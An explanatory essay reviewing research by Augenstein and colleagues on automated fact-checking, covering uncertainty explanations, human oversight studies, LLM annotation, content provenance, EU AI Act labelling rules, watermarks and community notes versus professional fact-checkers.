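Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, developed a method called CLUE that explains why a model is unsure. It starts from the probabilities that the model gives to three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. From these it calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread:

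u = −Σ P(verdict) × log P(verdict)

If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.39. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is about 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally probable verdicts.

CLUE then looks for the source of the uncertainty in pairs of phrases from the claim and the evidence. It selects pairs that seem to matter to the verdict, using the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly the model connects one word with another. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The fact-checking model then receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of how they affect its certainty. In a second version, CLUE also steers the model's attention towards those phrases while the model writes.

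To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues adapted the first of the 2023 tests. They inserted random words, recorded how much the entropy changed, and calculated whether explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed it most. The score is a correlation between −1 and 1. When they simply asked three models to explain their uncertainty, the scores ran from −0.13 to −0.03, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that had less effect. With the second version of CLUE, the scores rose to between 0.02 and 0.10. Even 0.10 is a weak correlation, so the explanations remain a poor guide to what made the model unsure.

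Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank explanations for 40 claims. The raters put a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Two of the three explanations for each claim came from CLUE, so random ranking would have put one of them first about 67% of the time. Each CLUE version ranked above the simple prompt, but the raters often disagreed with one another. They slightly preferred the first version overall, although the second was more faithful, so a developer who relied on user preferences would have chosen the less faithful one. Steering made the model stick to the selected phrases, some of which were fragments, and probably made the text less natural to read.

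### Whether explanations improve oversight

The usual argument for explanations in human oversight is that they help people notice a system's mistakes by showing them where to look. The objection is that a persuasive explanation may instead give people a reason to stop looking. *Show Me the Work* cites earlier research that offers some support for this objection. In one experiment, explanations did not change how lay people judged news stories, but did make them rely more on the system when it was wrong.

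*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection with 208 crowdworkers. Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and degree of certainty. One group got an explanation of the verdict, and another got a CLUE-generated explanation of the uncertainty. A control group got only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents. For each claim, participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

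One claim was that a windmill would never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system classified this as false. The verdict explanation was that the claim came from a distorted quotation and that, according to the original text, a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed matching phrases, such as "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim.

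| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness of explanation (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The groups differed in how often they used the AI's verdict, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore does not confirm the fear that explanations make people follow wrong advice. However, the researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

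The same figures weaken the argument for explanations. People who saw one were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between the first two rows is 39 points with an uncertainty explanation, 37 with a verdict explanation and 37 with neither. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation more helpful than the bare restatement. Ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helps people decide, though most evaluations of explanations, including the ranking in the CLUE paper, rely on opinions of this kind.

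Explanations did make participants far less likely to open all the evidence, presumably because the explanation seemed to cover it. This did no measurable harm in the study, where the documents were short, the explanations quoted them, and the researchers had edited the explanations for clarity. Reading less of the evidence could matter more in a newsroom, where reports are long and an explanation may quote selectively. Participants who trusted the system more also used the evidence less, so they were less likely to check for mistakes they were already inclined to accept.

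Warren and colleagues conclude that people could judge the AI's output because they had access to evidence. Participants named evidence as what they used most, in 68% of their decisions, and almost all of them opened at least some of it. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% did so. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it, or what a persuasive explanation does on its own, which is the case the objection is mainly about. Even with the documents one click away, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

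The researchers left out the names of the sources to avoid bias, so participants tried to guess how reliable a document was. Some took statistics as a sign of reliability. Professional fact-checkers would start by asking where the statistics came from, so the results may not carry over to them.

### The steps left to people

*Show Me the Work* ends by calling for systems that support fact-checkers rather than aim for full automation. It suggests that software can monitor social media, find claims and search documents, while people judge the sources and decide the verdict. This division of labour is close to the one in the joint paper on factuality.

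Some of the reasons are limits of the software. Many claims are partly true, and judging them takes local knowledge. Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet, and the fact-checker has to call an expert to get it. Tools also perform worse in many languages and accents. Better models could weaken most of these reasons, and some of the complaints from 2024 may already be out of date.

Other reasons to keep people involved in fact-checking would remain even if software were as good as they are at spotting falsehoods. A fact-checking organisation has to answer to its readers for its verdicts, and one participant described a system that labels claims true or false without explanation as censorship. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein also warn that a fully automated system may be easier to subvert when the political climate changes, though they don't present this as a finding.

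Augenstein has also tested whether a language model can replace people at annotation, the labelling of examples from which a smaller program learns. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), which she wrote with three co-authors, compared human labels with those from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The task was finding hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, not fact-checking. Classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, scored 0.725 to 0.740 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those trained on 25,974 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $43, did about as well, scoring 0.730 to 0.735. With equal numbers of labels, the human ones were slightly better, so the larger number of GPT-5.2 labels made up for their lower quality.

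The errors differed despite the similar scores. Classifiers trained on the model's labels flagged too many comments as hostile, especially when hostility towards immigrants was hard to distinguish from criticism of immigration policy. A platform that used such a classifier would remove more legitimate political speech. The average score does not show this, and someone has to decide which kind of error is worse.

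The researchers could see the difference only because people had labelled the 1,200 comments in the evaluation set. These annotators agreed only moderately. They also came from the same group of six who had labelled the human training data, which may have favoured the classifiers trained on it. Some of what counts as over-flagging may therefore reflect a different boundary between criticism and hostility.

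To save effort, a model can suggest a label for a person to review. In an experiment with 350 annotators, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that such suggestions did not make people faster at subjective tasks but did make them more confident. If fact-checkers reacted the same way to suggested verdicts, they would save no time and would be less likely to doubt a verdict and check it again.

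## What Augenstein asks of platforms, regulators and the public

Before ChatGPT, Augenstein wanted to give software a larger role than her later papers do. In a University of Copenhagen interview dated 5 October 2022, she proposed that social media algorithms check posts for false claims before anyone can read them, which the article calls a "misinformation firewall". She argued that later corrections often fail because people find it very hard to change their minds once they have read something untrue.

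Augenstein did not expect platforms to check posts voluntarily, because false ones bring them traffic and therefore money. She thought it would take "enormous political muscle" to make them do it. She also wanted journalists and politicians to check their own claims and each other's, and everyone to learn to read critically. She cited the Danish Broadcasting Corporation's decision to cancel its programme Detector as an example of society doing too little. Against deliberate campaigns, such as Russia's, she could only suggest fighting false content wherever it appears.

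These are Augenstein's own views. The firewall is the most specific of them and the hardest to defend. Suppose a platform gets a million posts a day, 1% of them false, and its filter correctly classifies 95% of true posts and 95% of false ones. It would stop 9,500 false posts and 49,500 true ones. In *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) criticised existing AI moderation tools for such false positives and for missing harmful posts.

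### Developers: uncertainty, documentation and open models

The jointly signed 2024 paper includes recommendations for developers in the table that Augenstein showed in Brussels. It recommends communicating the AI's uncertainty openly to address false statements, and better model documentation to address the confident tone. Model documentation is a published account of how developers built and tested a model and where it tends to fail. Each entry in the table is only a few words long, with no deadline or test of success.

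In the 2023 preprint, Augenstein and colleagues ask developers to tell users at the outset about a model's factual limits and its misleadingly authoritative tone, and to build chatbots that can support their answers with evidence. They also suggest letting users switch on an outside fact-checking service when accuracy is critical.

A general warning would have done little to help the homeowner who missed her grant deadline, because it would also have appeared beside the correct answers about heat pumps. She needed the chatbot to flag the date specifically as uncertain. That is much harder to do, because the developer has to find a measure of uncertainty that rises when the model is likely to be wrong.

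Outside researchers could help test such measures, but they often lack access to the models. In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025), Augenstein described a growing "disconnect" between academia and industry. She said this was because many of the best models are closed source and universities struggle to afford to train and experiment with LLMs. For 2025, she hoped for small models that perform well with less computing power, and expected more models for languages other than English. In her slides in Brussels that November, she linked closed models to a "reproducibility crisis" and urged continued investment in open science. She named no sum but pointed to the European Commission's new Resource for AI Science in Europe.

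According to the joint paper's preprint, freely available models make misuse harder to trace, and people who use them with bad intentions will ignore regulation. Yet the published table lists open-sourcing as a way to increase trust. Neither the table nor the slides explain how to weigh that benefit against the risk of misuse. Much of Augenstein's own research depends on open models, because only the company that owns a closed model can examine or change its internal workings.

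### How a provenance standard works, and where it fails

The table's most concrete suggestion for regulators is provenance standards, which record where content came from and what has happened to it since. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025) recommends that organisations use them to keep a verifiable history of what they put online.

Suppose the homeowner's municipality signs its grant notice. Its software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma in the notice. It adds details such as the publisher and the date, then signs the whole record with a private key, a secret number that only the municipality holds. A reader's software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the municipality's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, somebody with the private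 key signed the notice, and nobody has changed it since.

This works well against impersonation. A forger can copy a newspaper's layout and train a model on its reporters' style, but cannot produce the newspaper's signature without its key. However, if an official typed the wrong deadline into the notice, the signature would still be valid, because it shows who issued the text, not whether it is true.

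The provenance record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot or a copied paragraph doesn't carry it. As long as most honest content is unsigned, readers can't treat a missing signature as a bad sign. If they did, people who cannot sign, such as anonymous witnesses, would lose credibility along with forgers. The preprint suggests that provenance checks could limit the spread of fake content before it reaches many people, but using them this way would make the problem worse.

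Augenstein and colleagues note that such standards already exist for images and video, and propose similar methods to prove that a text is not AI-generated. Extending the standards to text is the weakest part of the idea, because writing has no equivalent of the moment when a camera takes a photograph and can sign it. Anyone can retype a chatbot's answer and sign it as their own.

### What European law now requires

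Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act takes almost the reverse approach, requiring AI-generated content to be marked instead of proving that other content was made without AI. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, as Kovalchuk explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026). Companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with one, and must mark generated content in a form that software can read. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes and label certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

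iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start of technical marking for text, images, audio and video. The later date probably ends a grace period for systems that were already on the market in August.

Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, reports four ways publishers may avoid the duty to label. Under the Act, for instance, a newspaper does not have to label a chatbot's draft if an editor has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

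Text is hard to mark because plain text has nowhere to attach a record. One solution is a watermark in the choice of words. Before each word, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two groups, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. A detector that knows the rule then checks whether the text contains more words from the favored groups than chance would explain. The 2023 preprint predicted that malicious users would find watermarks easy to get around, for example by paraphrasing, which replaces the chosen words.

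Watermarks may also harm accuracy. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) reports that they can cause factual errors even when the model has retrieved documents to work from, with a greater risk for strong watermarks and long texts. This makes sense, since watermarks alter word choice and a detail such as a deadline has only one correct date. The experiments covered selected types of fact in a controlled setting, and the researchers recommend testing watermarks for factuality rather than abandoning them.

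Article 50 therefore meets part of one request in the 2024 paper. It makes marking compulsory but does not require a chatbot to be accurate or to show uncertainty.

### Teaching the public

Labels and signatures help only people who know what they mean, which is one reason the joint paper also recommends education. The preprint proposes AI literacy programmes for all ages, graduate AI courses that emphasise ethics, and efforts to make people aware of generative AI's harms and their causes. It also suggests that experts publish tutorial videos and code explaining how ChatGPT works.

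This goes further than Augenstein's general call for critical reading in 2022, but it still leaves open how to tell whether a programme has worked. Augenstein and colleagues also warn, as she did not in 2022, that sceptical people may stop trusting reliable sources too and become more vulnerable to conspiracy theories. A programme that only lowered belief in everything would make students worse at telling true from false, so programmes need to be tested on true claims as well as false ones.

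### Platforms: keep the fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers, whom it accused of bias, and rely on community notes instead. Users write and rate these notes, which correct social media posts. X, then called Twitter, had launched the first large system of this kind in 2021.

The paper on community moderation appeared that May with sixteen authors, again in alphabetical order. Augenstein's role is clearer than in the 2024 paper, because the author statement names her as one of three people who conceived it and one of five who wrote the first draft. Three of the other authors work for fact-checking organisations, which have an interest in the outcome. This is a reason to look closely at the figures, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

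A volunteer proposes a note, and other contributors rate how helpful it is. The system publishes the note only if people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes rate it helpful, so a large majority from one political camp isn't enough.

There are good reasons for this design. In May 2024 the world had only 439 fact-checking projects, whereas X can draw on thousands of volunteers. These volunteers can write under pseudonyms in countries where fact-checkers face threats. One study found that groups of 20 to 30 laypeople with different politics could reach accurate verdicts faster than experts. In another, people in the United States, regardless of their politics, trusted notes more than simple warning flags.

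Augenstein and colleagues accept that notes are promising but argue that they work less well in practice. The required agreement makes notes acceptable to both camps, but it takes 15.5 hours on average to reach, and in one comparison the crowd was quicker than experts in less than 6% of cases. On divisive political subjects contributors rarely agree, so a note may stay hidden even when the evidence is clear.

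Evidence on whether notes reduce the spread of false posts is mixed. Posts labeled misleading in notes got 37% fewer retweets than posts labeled not misleading, but the notes may not have caused the gap, since the posts themselves were different. One research group first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, but found no effect on engagement in a later analysis.

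The argument from trust has held up better, though the study tested notes against flags that gave no explanation, so readers may simply have preferred an explanation, whoever wrote it. Augenstein and colleagues also cite research in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false claims even among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

They call the choice between the two systems "a false dichotomy" and propose combining them. Volunteers would handle already checked claims and flag new, risky ones for professionals. Platforms would share notes, so that a correction on one could appear beside the same claim on another. AI could merge several one-sided notes into a version more people accept, or draft notes for people to rate. They suggest only briefly that policymakers could mandate transparency and common standards.

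These are the most specific recommendations Augenstein has signed, and a platform could start on several of them immediately. The riskiest is to let fact-checkers approve notes that have some support but fall short of the threshold because of partisan objections. This would allow some accurate notes to be published, but users who accept the present system because no expert can overrule them might stop trusting it. The paper does not test how they would react.

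### How far notes depend on professional work

A platform cannot simply replace fact-checkers with volunteers if the volunteers already rely on them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) measured how much volunteers on X rely on fact-checkers. Augenstein is the last of the paper's four authors, all at the University of Copenhagen.

The researchers downloaded all 1.5 million notes written between January 2021 and 6 January 2025. Raters had found 135,000 helpful and 51,000 unhelpful, and the rest had too few ratings for a verdict. The researchers removed non-English notes, notes on posts that were not misleading, and notes about advertising, spam or phishing, which left 664,000. They then sorted the links in these notes by type of source, using a list of fact-checking organisations, a search for "fact-check" in the web address,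 and GPT-4 for sites they had not classified by hand.

At least 5% of the notes linked to a fact-checking source. The share was 7% among helpful notes and 1% among unhelpful ones. An earlier study reported 1.2% overall, but it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as news. Part of the increase therefore comes from a broader but reasonable definition.

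The researchers also used GPT-4 to classify 8,000 notes and their posts by whether they concerned a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. Half of the notes had a fact-checking link and half did not. GPT-4 put 44% of those with a link in this category, and 22% of those without. On 100 examples that two of the researchers had labelled, it scored 0.85 out of a perfect 1.

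Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation "heavily relies on professional fact-checking", but their figures suggest a weaker reliance. Half the notes in their sample linked to a fact-checker, compared with only 7% of all helpful notes. If the sample matched that share, about 13% of helpful notes on broader narratives would link to a fact-checker, compared with 5% of other helpful notes. So even on conspiracy theories, most helpful notes have no visible link to a fact-checker.

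Links probably understate how much volunteers rely on fact-checks, because a volunteer can read a fact-check and cite only the documents it led to. But a link does not prove that the volunteer needed the fact-check to write the note. To test whether volunteers need fact-checks, researchers would have to compare notes from before and after fact-checkers lost funding, and this dataset ends in the month of Meta's announcement.

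The case that notes depend on journalism more broadly is stronger. In the earlier study, 55% of links in notes went to news sites. Meta and Google have also helped to fund fact-checking organisations, so notes on X have drawn on work that other companies partly paid for. If every platform leaves the others to pay for this work, volunteers will have less to cite.

The findings only partly rebut the argument from scale. Volunteers can repeat an existing check across thousands of posts, but somebody has to do the original research. The findings also don't show that notes are less trusted than professional fact-checks. They do count against Meta's charge that fact-checkers are biased, at least on X. A note there becomes "helpful" only when people who usually disagree both rate it well, and notes that cite fact-checkers are more likely than other notes to succeed.
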